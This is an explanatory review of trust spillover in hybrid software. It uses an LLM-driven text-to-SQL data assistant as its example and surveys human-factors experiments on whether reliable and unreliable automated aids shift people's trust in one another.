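# Trust spillover from conventional software to generative AI in hybrid systems

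## What does it mean to trust one part of a software system?

Trust spillover is a change in people's trust in one part of a system, or in their use of it, that comes from the behaviour of another part. Researchers first studied it in simulated process plants and simulated flight, where one operator works with several automated aids at once. It now matters for ordinary software too, because many products join two kinds of component. A deterministic component gives the same output for the same input by fixed rules, as a database query or a calculator does. A generative component produces new text, code or images from a learned model, and its output can be fluent and wrong. A product that contains both is a hybrid system. (The term has narrower uses. Van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, complain that researchers use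 it rather nebulously, and build their own definition from the ways an AI architecture can combine learning with symbolic reasoning.)

### A data assistant, with numbers

A manager using a data assistant might type a question in plain English, such as how many customers in the north ordered twice last quarter. A language model translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database runs the query and returns a table, which a model then summarizes in a sentence or two.

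Products of this kind are in daily use. *Query Carefully* (2025) describes an interface to a medical database that shows the generated SQL, the result table and a short written answer together. In *CoeusBI*, Lian, Li and colleagues report a system at the Chinese search company Baidu that has thousands of users a day. In this system, language-model agents draft a query and a deterministic compiler converts the draft into SQL. OpenAI launched a data agent in September 2026 but published no accuracy benchmark with it, as Kerner (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*.

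The reliability of a component is the share of cases in which it does its job correctly. Suppose the assistant's query is right 90% of the time, the database 99.9% and the summary 95%. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The answer is right only if every step is right, which happens with probability

0.90 × 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.854,

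or about 85.4% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 fail because the query is wrong, about one because the database malfunctions, and about 45 because the model misreports a correct table. Independence is a convenient assumption here and not a crucial one. If the errors never fell on the same question, the assistant would be right 84.9% of the time; if they overlapped as much as they could, 90%.

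The database is the most dependable part of the product, but its working correctly is almost no evidence that the product's answer is true. If the manager learned that the database had worked perfectly on a given question, the chance of a right answer would rise only from 85.4% to 85.5%.

The 90% figure is too high for current query-writing systems. On BIRD, a widely used test of query writing, human data engineers and database students score 92.96%. The leading system in June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2, scored 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Replacing 90% with 80.04% lowers the assistant's overall figure to about 76%. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audits a subset of BIRD and a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, and finds errors throughout the questions and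 reference answers, so published scores depend partly on the quality of the answer key.

### Why a wrong query looks like a right one

A database rejects only some bad queries. *TAHOE* (2026) separates syntax errors, where the SQL is invalid and the database refuses it, from semantic errors, where the SQL runs but returns the wrong data. Only a syntax error produces an error message. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a semantic error in a banking database. The question is how many clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The generated query writes the branch name in the wrong form, searches for "Female" where the database stores "F", and joins two tables on columns that do not correspond. It returns 0, but the right answer is 26. If only the branch name and gender code were fixed, the bad join would still give 23, which is worse in one respect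 because it looks plausible and is less likely to be checked.

Most query failures are semantic errors. *Reward Blindness* (2026) tabulates failures for four query-writing systems, all running on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simplest system wrote 684 wrong queries, of which 589 (86%) were semantic errors. The most accurate system wrote 497 wrong queries, and because 490 of them (99%) were semantic errors, the database almost never returned an error when that system failed.

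Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, found that even people who could read SQL submitted wrong answers from queries that ran without errors. They gave 20 analysts and graduate students 12 tasks each on the same databases. Ten used a commercial query assistant backed by GPT-4o, and ten wrote the SQL by hand. One task asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten assistant users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, which included authors with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Queries that ran cleanly and gave a plausible result accounted for 34 of the 65 wrong answers in the assistant group and 26 of the 43 in the hand-written group. So the lack of warning on the screen comes from the database, whoever wrote the query. Assistant users got 46% of the tasks right against 64% for the others, but with only 20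 participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study measured behaviour (answers and completion times) and has no usable trust ratings. Both groups also used the same databases, so the study can't show whether trust spills over in either direction.

### Deterministic and reliable are different properties

Deterministic software can still be incorrect, as the Adam query shows. The database will return 39 every time the query runs on the same data. Bugs in conventional programs can be just as consistent. A report that starts the financial year in the wrong month is wrong in the same way on every run, and the steadiness of the figure may even reassure the people who read it.

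An engineer can also make a language model repeatable by having it always choose its most probable next word and by fixing the software and hardware it runs on. The same question then produces the same query, whether or not the query is correct. In a similar anecdote from *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026), ChatGPT made the same mistakes every time, and its review pass corrected a row count but approved two wrong conclusions. Asking the same question twice therefore tests only repeatability.

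Reliability also depends on how one defines the job. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) expresses it as the percentage of events in which the automation correctly performs an intended function. The intended function of a database is to execute the query it receives. When it returns 39, it has done that job, and the case counts towards its 99.9%. Counting the people called Adam, which is what the manager wanted, is the job of the assistant as a whole. Much of the confusion about hybrid systems comes from treating the database's reliability figure as if it also covered the assistant's job.

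### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of the older automation research. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) note in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that this is also the most common definition in AI research.

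Reliance is what a person does with a component's output, such as accepting it, checking it or overriding it. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. For example, an analyst believes that the query writer usually picks the right tables, so she trusts it, decides to use its figure and pastes the figure into a report. Other factors can intervene at each link. She might paste a figure she doubts because of a deadline, or check one she trusts because an audit rule requires it.

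Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance differently. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire or a single rating, and reliance by recording what people did, such as how often they switched their answer after seeing the machine's. Scharowski and colleagues insist that a study that records only acceptance has not measured trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of research on programming assistants in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. They point out that some articles treat a high acceptance rate as trust, although many developers use these tools while distrusting their accuracy. The distinction matters in practice for spillover because a reliable component might raise people's ratings of a neighbouring component without changing how often they check it, or the reverse.

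Over-reliance means accepting a component's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing an output that was right. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. A researcher can therefore count over-reliance only in cases where the output is wrong. With the data assistant, those are the 100 bad queries in every 1,000, plus the misreported tables. Someone who accepts the other answers without checking them is careless but has not over-relied on the assistant in those cases.

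### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits its object.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a component and what that component can do. They draw it as a graph with capability along one axis and trust up the other. On the diagonal, trust is calibrated; above it lies overtrust and below it distrust. An analyst who rates the query writer at 97 out of 100 when it is right 90% of the time sits above the line. (A trust rating and a percentage are different sorts of quantity, and putting them on a shared scale is a simplification, though a hard one to do without.)

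Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the vendor ships one version of the query writer that is right 60% of the time and later another that is right 95% of the time, the analyst's trust rating might move from 78 to 83. That would be poor resolution, because trust rose only 5 points when reliability rose 35.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or situation. Lee and See distinguish functional from temporal specificity. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust reflects the capabilities of each function, and low when it reflects the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment and from one context to the next. The analyst's trust in the query writer would then fall when a question needs five tables instead of one, and recover afterwards.

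Good calibration does not guarantee good specificity. A user with a single opinion of the data assistant might rate everything in it at 85. That rating is almost exactly right for the final answer but too low for every component, because errors accumulate along the chain and even the weakest component is right 90% of the time. Another user might average the three components and rate everything at 95. That user underrates the database, overrates the query writer, and expects 50 wrong answers in 1,000 when there will be 146.

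### One judgement or several

The human-factors literature calls these habits component-specific trust and system-wide trust. Component-specific trust means judging each component by its own record. System-wide trust means judging several components as one unit, so that experience with one changes trust in the others. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) compared the two in an early experiment with aids of unequal reliability. Lopez and colleagues classify any effect of one component on trust in another as system-wide trust, however slight. By that rule, a person who lowers their trust rating by 30 points for a faulty aid and two points for its neighbour is in the same class as a person who lowers both ratings by 30, so the size of the change is usually more informative than the label.

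What counts as a component depends on what the user can see. Lopez and colleagues argue that people divide a system according to its apparent complexity, which they learn from the interface and from use, rather than according to the underlying software. A data assistant may look like one component if it displays only its final sentence, but users have at least three components to judge if it also shows the SQL and the table.

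It is sometimes sensible to judge a system as a whole. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that can run safely only if all its subsystems work, so one failure is a good reason to stop using everything. The data assistant resembles that plant when the manager is deciding whether to act on the final answer, because a fault in any part spoils the answer. An unreliable query writer should lower her trust in the answer, but it gives her much less reason to lower her trust in the database. The term spillover refers to that drop in her trust in the database.

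### Pull-down, pull-up and contrast

Spillover is a causal notion, so showing it requires a comparison in which the neighbouring component's behaviour differs while the record of the component being judged stays the same. The table gives hypothetical examples involving an analyst who uses the data assistant.

| Effect | What the neighbour does | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-down | The query writer makes obvious mistakes | Her rating of the database falls, though it has made no errors | She exports raw records and recounts them by hand |
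| Pull-up | The database returns exact totals for months | Her rating of the query writer rises, though its record is unchanged | She stops reading the SQL before using a figure |
| Contrast, downwards | The database returns exact totals for months | Her rating of the query writer falls, because it looks careless by comparison | She reads even the simplest queries line by line |
| Contrast, upwards | The query writer makes obvious mistakes | Her rating of the database rises, because it looks better by comparison | She drops a routine check on imported data |

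In pull-down, an unreliable component lowers trust in a reliable one, and in pull-up, a reliable component raises trust in an unreliable one. A contrast effect moves trust in a component away from trust in its neighbour. When a reliable component sits beside an unreliable one, pull-up therefore predicts more trust in the unreliable component, while downward contrast predicts less. If half of a product's users show pull-up and half show downward contrast, the average rating will not change, and a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that neither effect occurred.

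Most of the older experiments tested for pull-down, a loss of trust in good aids when a bad one is placed among them. Hybrid software raises the reverse question of whether reliable deterministic components lead people to trust the generative ones, or rely on them, more than their record warrants. A second question is whether component-level labels, which appear in the interface and tell users which component produced an output or how reliable it is, change what users rely on.

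Pull-up can improve an analyst's calibration if she badly underrates a good query writer. But when pull-up is harmful, it does much more harm than pull-down. If pull-down makes her recheck the database on all 1,000 questions, she wastes a good deal of time and finds about one fault. Suppose she normally reads every generated query and spots four in five of the bad ones, so she misses 20 of the 100. If pull-up leads her to read only one query in four, she misses 80. Most of those 80 will run cleanly and return a believable number, so she is unlikely to learn of them afterwards and lower her trust.

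## Does one unreliable aid lower trust in the reliable aids beside it?

In simulated flight and drone tasks, researchers have repeatedly found that when one of several aids is unreliable, people trust the reliable ones less, check them more often and respond to them more slowly. Studies of people with days of practice or years of professional experience have mostly found no such effect. This research is about pull-down, in which an unreliable aid lowers trust in reliable ones. Very little of it bears on pull-up, in which reliable aids raise trust in an unreliable one.

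### Two gauges and a moving target

The system-wide account of trust in automation goes back to an experiment by Keller and Rice. Their 36 participants followed a moving target on a screen, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for signs of a system failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, whose advice participants could agree with or ignore, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that people merged their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system.

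They also wrote a journal article on the same kind of task, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014) gives the reliabilities as 100%, 85% or 75%, depending on the condition, and reports that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. It also mentions two weaknesses: the participants were few and came from a single university, and with only two gauges the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

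If people merge their trust in two aids into a single value, trust in the worse aid should rise as trust in the better one falls. Suppose one aid is right 100% of the time and the other 75%, and a participant gives equal weight to her experience of each. She will put both at 87.5%, which underrates the good aid by 12.5 points and overrates the bad one by the same amount. Taken literally, then, Keller and Rice's conclusion predicts that people will also depend too much on the worse aid. But Winter and colleagues describe only the fall in trust in the better aid. The rise in trust in the worse one is an untested implication of the theory that Keller and Rice used to explain that fall. Lopez and colleagues, reviewing the gauge experiments as a group, add that trust in the reliable aids fell by less than trust in the unreliable one, so the merging was partial and people could still tell the aids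 apart to some extent.

### More gauges, and two kinds of error

One bad aid out of two is a large share, and later experiments reduced it by adding more reliable aids. Rice and Geels used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and still found that the imperfect aid lowered trust in the others. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight aids in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that one of those eight was 70% reliable for some participants and 100% reliable for others. Participants still treated the aids as a group, even though the other seven performed equally well in both cases.

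If people judge each aid by the average reliability of the group, one bad aid should lower their trust in the others less as more good aids are added. With one aid at 70% and seven at 100%, the mean is 96.25%, so they would underrate each perfect aid by less than four points. A much larger drop would mean that people give extra weight to the bad aid, perhaps because its errors are easier to remember.

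Geels-Blair and colleagues also compared two kinds of error: false alarms, in which the aid reports a failure when nothing is wrong, and misses, in which it stays silent during a real failure. False alarms produced the stronger pull-down. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) describe the same eight-gauge design in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* and report data on behaviour. The model in their title, which comes from the researcher Joachim Meyer, divides people's responses to an alarm system into compliance, which is acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which in Meyer's narrower use of the word is holding off while the aid is silent. Both kinds of error reduced compliance with the seven perfect aids and reliance on them, and false alarms reduced both more.

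The most likely reason is that people notice false alarms more readily than misses. When the aid falsely reports a failure, the operator checks the gauge and sees a normal reading. After a miss, nothing prompts the operator to check, and one who is busy elsewhere may never find out that anything went wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of an automated target-recognition system, used the same reasoning to predict lower trust in a version that gave more false alarms. It found no difference in trust between the high and low false-alarm versions when their overall reliability was equal. That result concerns trust in the faulty system itself, so it doesn't contradict the finding about neighbouring aids, but it does make this explanation less secure.

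If noticeability is the right explanation, a generated query that runs cleanly but returns the wrong number would do little to lower the analyst's trust in the database beside the data assistant. Such an error is like a miss, since nothing prompts her to look. A visibly garbled answer would lower her trust in the database more.

Most of these experiments share an author, Stephen Rice, but Lopez and colleagues list three studies by other groups that found pull-down when people used drones to identify targets or supervised several automated displays. The largest experiment for which a sample size is given here is *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), with 96 participants. They monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both high and low workload, and the researchers measured their behaviour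 through how well they performed and where they looked. Lopez and colleagues count the outcome as system-wide trust, but nobody used the 95% display alongside equally reliable ones, so the design can't show whether the worse displays lowered trust in the best one or the best one raised trust in the others. People who treat all three displays alike may be watching the best one too closely, the worst one too little, or both.

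### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice and his colleagues then used online surveys to study the question among passengers and drivers. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks drop by mistake, and the pilot explains that the automation controlling them has failed and that there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Respondents then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen, on a scale from −3 to +3.

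Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans. They also gave another 120 Americans a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full, and asked them to rate the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

The surveys report their effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the variation due to other factors is set aside. The last column below converts the overall effect into a more familiar unit, the gap between the two groups' average ratings in standard deviations. (The conversion assumes groups of roughly equal size.)

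| Survey | Failed device | Overall effect of the failure | Did the effect differ by device? | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | Oxygen masks | 0.09 | Barely: 0.02 (p = 0.066) | about 0.6 |
| Rice and colleagues, flight | Oxygen masks | 0.37 | Yes: 0.29 | about 1.5 |
| Rice and colleagues, car | Low-fuel light | 0.33 | Yes: 0.30 | about 1.4 |

The American effects look enormous, but the overall figure averages all five devices, including the one that failed. A person who lost trust only in the oxygen masks would still add to it. This matters little in the European survey, because trust in most of the working devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks. In the American surveys, the fall varied a great deal from device to device. Rice and colleagues report that distrust did spread to the other four devices, but give no separate effect size for those devices,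 so 0.37 and 0.33 do not measure spillover. The same oxygen-mask story also produced a small, even drop in one sample and a large, uneven one in the other, which is a little worrying.

These surveys measured only opinion, since respondents did not fly in the aircraft, drive the car or have to decide whether to use a device. They also had no record of how the autopilot or the brakes had performed, whereas Keller and Rice's participants could watch each aid work. Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to assume that the failed component is related to the others. That seems harsh, because a driver who finds a broken warning light in a rental car has some reason to wonder how well the company maintains the brakes. Both scenarios also involved false alarms, the kind of error that spread the most distrust in the eight-gauge experiment, so the surveys may overstate how much distrust a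 less noticeable failure would spread.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether about a dozen characteristics, including age, gender, income and knowledge of automation, predicted who was most prone to pull-down. Only how negative people said they felt when automated devices fail predicted how much trust they lost in the working devices. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Finding the same predictor in both surveys makes a fluke less likely, although testing 12 characteristics in a group of about 50 people can easily produce one. However, respondents reported these feelings after reading about a failure and rating the devices, so their ratings may have influenced their answers.

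### People who kept their judgements separate

In the oldest experiments on the question, an unreliable aid did not lower trust in the reliable ones beside it. Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, and the other two worked perfectly. According to Lopez and colleagues, trust in the faulty subsystem changed independently of trust in the other two. Participants rated their trust in each subsystem separately, which may have encouraged them to think of the subsystems as separate. But Lopez and colleagues adapted their own trust question from these studies, and other researchers found that an unreliable device lowered trust in reliable ones even when participants were asked about each device in turn, so the form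 of the question can't be the whole explanation.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a newer US Air Force experiment, in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots flew six missions, and on each they monitored four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and picked one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone. It did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable drones, but dealing with it added to their workload.

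Thirteen people is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent. In a simple within-pilot comparison, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a pull-down half that size. Lyons told Dolan that the study needs replication, but also pointed out that earlier work had tested the effect only in the laboratory.

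In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed railway signallers at work in four British control centres. The signallers used Automatic Route Setting, software that sets train routes according to the timetable, and each had at least five years' experience with it. The 21 who filled in a questionnaire all agreed that the software performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Their overall trust in it was about neutral.

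Lee and See call this temporal specificity. It concerns a single piece of software, with no other aid beside it that could lose trust. It does show that people can hold two opposite opinions of the same product for years and act on both. A signaller can switch the software off for one stretch of track, or set a route before the software does, and leave the rest on automatic. Interventions took up 9% of the observed time on average, and only one signaller chose not to use the software at all. Most of the observations fell on days with few problems, so the evidence for the poor opinion of its work during disruption comes only from the questionnaire.

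Balfe and colleagues also compared stated trust with behaviour. Signallers who intervened less than others at the same workstation were more likely to agree that they trusted the software and understood how it works. The study tested 19 people's responses to 19 statements against three kinds of activity. Of these 57 tests, about three would be expected to be significant by chance, and nine were. The link is therefore probably real, but the result for any single statement could be due to chance.

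### Why the results differ

Lopez and colleagues suggest that whether an unreliable aid lowers trust in the reliable ones may depend on how much freedom people have. Studies that find this effect tend to impose a time limit, a difficult main task or a second task. People under that load may feel they have to rely on the automation as a whole, and they have little chance to tell the reliable aids from the unreliable ones.

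In one experiment, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either manually or through an automated assistant, with no time limit and no penalty for mistakes. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room but still worked perfectly in the other rooms. Trust fell only for the living-room automation. Trust in the other rooms' automation rose from about 46 to about 65 out of 100 among students who heard one voice for the whole house, and stayed the same among those who heard a different voice in each room. Across both groups, students used the automation more often in the reliable rooms and less often in the living room.

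The rise might be an upward contrast effect, which Ross had also reported in 2008. It might also be simple learning, because the students rated perfect automation at 46 after 12 trials, which left plenty of room for their trust to grow. Lopez and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they had no group that worked with four perfect rooms throughout. Neither the ratings nor the behaviour showed any sign of pull-down.

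The table shows how the conditions line up with the results.

| Study | Participants' experience | Load and freedom | Measure | Pull-down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Rice | Novices | Tracking task at the same time | Behaviour | Yes |
| Geels-Blair and colleagues | Novices | Difficult main task | Behaviour | Yes |
| The three surveys | None; an imagined event | No task at all | Stated trust | Yes |
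| Lee and Moray | Several days with the system | Free to work by hand | Stated trust | No |
| Lyons and colleagues | Expert pilots | Demanding mission | Stated trust | None detected |
| Lopez and colleagues | Under an hour | Free, no time limit | Both | No |

Workload alone does not explain the pattern. Pull-down remained when Rice and Geels removed the tracking task. The survey respondents had no work to do and still rated the landing gear lower, while the pilots were very busy and showed no detectable effect. Foroughi and colleagues varied workload within one experiment, but they had no group whose displays were all reliable, so the experiment can't show how much an unreliable display lowers trust in a reliable one at either workload level.

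Freedom to work by hand fits the results better. Lee and Moray's participants had it, and so did the students with the smart home. It also lets people treat components differently, since they can take over the one that fails and leave the others running. Keller and Rice's participants could ignore an aid and read the gauge themselves, but only by taking their eyes off the target. The surveys are harder to classify, because an airline passenger has no manual alternative to the flaps and a respondent who is only asked for an opinion has nothing to decide. No study in the table varied time pressure separately from the rest of the task, so any effect it has can't be separated from those of workload and freedom to work by hand.

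Trust also tends to be specific to each aid when people have long experience with the aids. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies that ran over several days, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), and all three found specific trust. There is a statistical reason to expect this. An aid that is right 85% of the time has about a one in five chance of making no mistakes in its first ten trials, and a newcomer who sees such a run cannot tell the aid from a perfect one. The chance of no mistakes in 50 trials is about 3 in 10,000. People who have seen little of each aid therefore have more reason to judge it by the aids around it.

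The smart-home students had less than an hour's practice, yet an unreliable device did not lower their trust in the reliable ones, so long experience can't be a requirement. The pilots had flown fighters for years but had no such experience with the simulated drones. If expertise protected them, it was probably a general habit of judging each piece of equipment separately rather than familiarity with each drone. When Lopez and colleagues published their study in 2022, nobody had tested the effect of exposure directly by giving some people more time with the same system than others.

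Experience and the freedom to work by hand also tend to occur together, as they did for Lee and Moray's participants, so their effects are difficult to separate. An experiment could separate them by giving novices and practised users the same mixture of aids and letting half of each group work by hand. That would be more informative than another replication with students and gauges. An analyst who has used a data assistant for months and can write SQL herself is much like Lee and Moray's operators, and would probably still trust the database after the assistant wrote several bad queries. A new colleague who cannot read SQL and has a report due in an hour is closer to Keller and Rice's participants.

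## Does a reliable aid raise trust in an unreliable one beside it?

Few researchers have tested whether a reliable aid raises trust in an unreliable one beside it. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, tested for spillover in both directions. Her participants rated an unreliable aid slightly higher when it worked beside a reliable one, but they agreed with its advice no more often. The rise in ratings is statistically fragile, and almost two-thirds of it came from people who believed the aids were other students.

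### Two rooms at a time

Ross's 329 participants, most of them about 21 years old, monitored two ground robots searching an office building after a terrorist attack. Each robot sent back five-second videos of rooms, and participants reported whether each room held a terrorist, a bomb, an unconscious civilian or nothing. An aid suggested an answer for each video, which participants could accept or ignore. They judged 60 videos from each robot in about ten minutes, without knowing how reliable the aids were. A control group of 33 worked without aids.

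Some participants had two aids that were right 75% of the time, some had two that were right 95% of the time, and some had one of each. Ross also varied how she described the aids, presenting them as two students who had already done the task, two identical robots, or two robots of different design running different algorithms. She had actually fixed all the suggestions in advance. This gave nine groups of about 33 people each.

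The matched pairs show how people judge a 75% reliable aid beside one that is no better. This gives a baseline for comparing how they judge the same aid beside a 95% reliable one.

Ross chose the two reliability levels, 75% and 95%, after testing six on other participants, who used one aid each. People without an aid got about 82% of the videos in that test right, so she expected the 75% aid to be less accurate than its user and the 95% aid to be more accurate. Watching two feeds at once was harder, and unaided accuracy fell to about 77%, so the weaker aid was roughly as accurate as its user.

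After the last video, she measured stated trust with one question about each aid, answered on a nine-point scale. She measured reliance by agreement, the share of videos on which a participant's answer matched the aid's.

### A small rise in ratings and none in agreement

The table gives her results for all three descriptions of the aids together. The last column converts her test statistics into two-tailed p-values.

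| Measure | Beside an equally reliable aid | Beside the other kind of aid | Size of effect (standard deviations) | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 75% aid | 5.59 | 6.03 | +0.24 | 0.09 |
| Trust in the 95% aid | 7.07 | 6.84 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with the 75% aid | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with the 95% aid | 84.7% | 83.0% | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Ross reports the rise in trust in the weak aid as significant (t(196) = 1.71, p = 0.04), using a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction as evidence. She had predicted a rise, so the choice is defensible. But when one group's ratings moved against her predictions, she switched to a two-tailed test for that comparison. Switching tests in this way raises the chance of reporting a non-existent effect from 5% to 7.5%, because it allows a 5% chance of error in the predicted direction and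 another 2.5% in the opposite one. On a two-tailed test, the rise is not significant, and the true change could lie anywhere from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.95.

The gap between the two aids gives firmer evidence. When both of a participant's aids were equally reliable, the 95% aids were rated 1.48 points higher than the 75% aids. When participants had one of each, the difference was 0.81. Ross did not test this narrowing, but an approximate test using her means and standard deviations gives a two-tailed p of about 0.03. So the two ratings probably moved towards each other, although the data are too noisy to establish either shift separately.

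Ross's experiment was too small to establish which was stronger, the upward bias in trust or the downward bias, though she concluded that the upward bias was much stronger. On average, the weak aid gained 0.44 points and the strong one lost 0.23, but the difference between those changes is 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.37.

Some participants may also have forgotten which aid was which, since they watched two feeds at once and rated the aids afterwards from memory. If 23% of them had confused the two aids, the gap would have narrowed by as much as it did without any spillover. But identical robots should be the easiest to mix up, and the gap narrowed less for them (from 1.58 to 1.00) than for robots of different design (from 1.63 to 0.49). This counts against the explanation, although with 33 people in a group the comparison is only suggestive.

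### People, different robots and identical robots

The overall average combines three rather different patterns. The next table shows how much trust in each aid and agreement with it changed, in standard deviations, when it worked beside an aid of the other reliability level. A positive number for the 75% aid indicates pull-up, and a negative number for the 95% aid indicates pull-down.

| What participants thought the aids were | Trust in the 75% aid | Agreement with the 75% aid | Trust in the 95% aid | Agreement with the 95% aid |
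|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | +0.59 | −0.07 | +0.35 | −0.32 |
| Two different robots | +0.23 | +0.26 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| Two identical robots | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.37 | −0.31 |

Participants who thought they were working with students rated both of them higher in a mixed pair. The weak student's rating rose from 5.40 to 6.30, a significant change even on a two-tailed test. The strong student's rating rose from 6.65 to 7.21, which is not significant but would be an upward contrast effect if it were real. Merging the two judgements cannot explain both rises, because it would have lowered the strong student's rating. Ross also notes a problem with the disguise. She made the two faces by averaging many photographs, and some participants thought they looked suspiciously alike.

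When one robot was strong and the other weak, trust rose in the weak one and fell in the strong one, as the merging account predicts. Participants rated the strong robot at 6.64 and the weak one at 6.15, a difference that was not significant (one-tailed p = 0.10). With 33 participants, the true gap could be as large as about 1.2 points, so the result does not show that they saw the robots as equal. Even a gap that large would be smaller than the 1.63 points that separated strong and weak robots in matched pairs. Ross warns that, in practice, this shift in trust could let a reliable machine mask the failings of an unreliable one.

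When the two aids were identical robots, the reliable one did not raise trust in the unreliable one. Ross had predicted the reverse order, with the most spillover between identical robots and the least between people, reasoning that people see two humans as independent. Because nobody predicted the observed pattern, and each effect in the table has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, the ranking of the three groups should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

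The robot groups are more relevant to software than the human one. In the two robot groups combined, trust in the weak aid rose by about a quarter of a point, which is well within the range of chance (p is about 0.45). Trust in the strong robot fell significantly, by about 0.6 points (p is about 0.02). Ross's statement that trust is biased upwards more than downwards therefore depends on the participants who thought students were advising them. Between machines, her figures suggest that a weak aid lowers trust in a strong one more than the strong one raises trust in the weak one, although the difference is again too small for the data to confirm.

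Pull-down also looks larger in the oxygen-mask survey by Winter and colleagues, where trust fell by about 0.6 standard deviations overall. But those respondents had only read a story, while Ross's participants had seen 60 suggestions from each aid, so their trust in one aid was less open to influence from the other.

### Why ratings and behaviour came apart

Overall, people said they trusted the weak aid more but did not agree with it more often. They agreed with the strong aid less often, though they did not clearly trust it less. Ross offers several explanations.

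She suggests that people may be more cautious with actions than with words. A generous rating has no consequences, while a wrong answer about a bomb counts as an error. This would explain why agreement with the weak aid did not rise along with its rating. It does not explain why agreement with the strong aid fell, because disagreeing with an aid that was right 95% of the time was usually a mistake.

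Her second suggestion explains that fall better. Seeing two aids of unequal quality may have made it more acceptable to disagree with either, even as participants became more willing to give the weak one some credit. Participants with two strong aids rated their workload no lower than the others did, which Ross takes as a sign that participants kept examining the videos themselves however good the aids were.

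The timing of the measurements may also have played a part. Ross recorded agreement on every video but asked about trust only once, at the end. A mistake by the weak aid might make someone doubt the strong aid on the next video, and the agreement figures would include each of these lapses. By the end, the same person might have only a vague impression that both aids were fairly good. Ross had avoided asking for ratings throughout because the answers might reflect only whether the aid had just been right. She recommends repeating the experiment with ratings after each video, which would show whether trust and agreement still differ.

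Much of the split between trust and agreement may be noise. The effect on trust in the weak aid was 0.24 standard deviations and the effect on agreement was 0.01, but each estimate could be off by about 0.28 in either direction, and the difference between them is not significant (p is roughly 0.2). In the group with different robots, there was no split, since trust and agreement both rose for the weak aid and both fell for the strong one. The split was clearest among people who believed they were working with students. Their trust in the weak student rose by 0.59 standard deviations, while agreement did not change.

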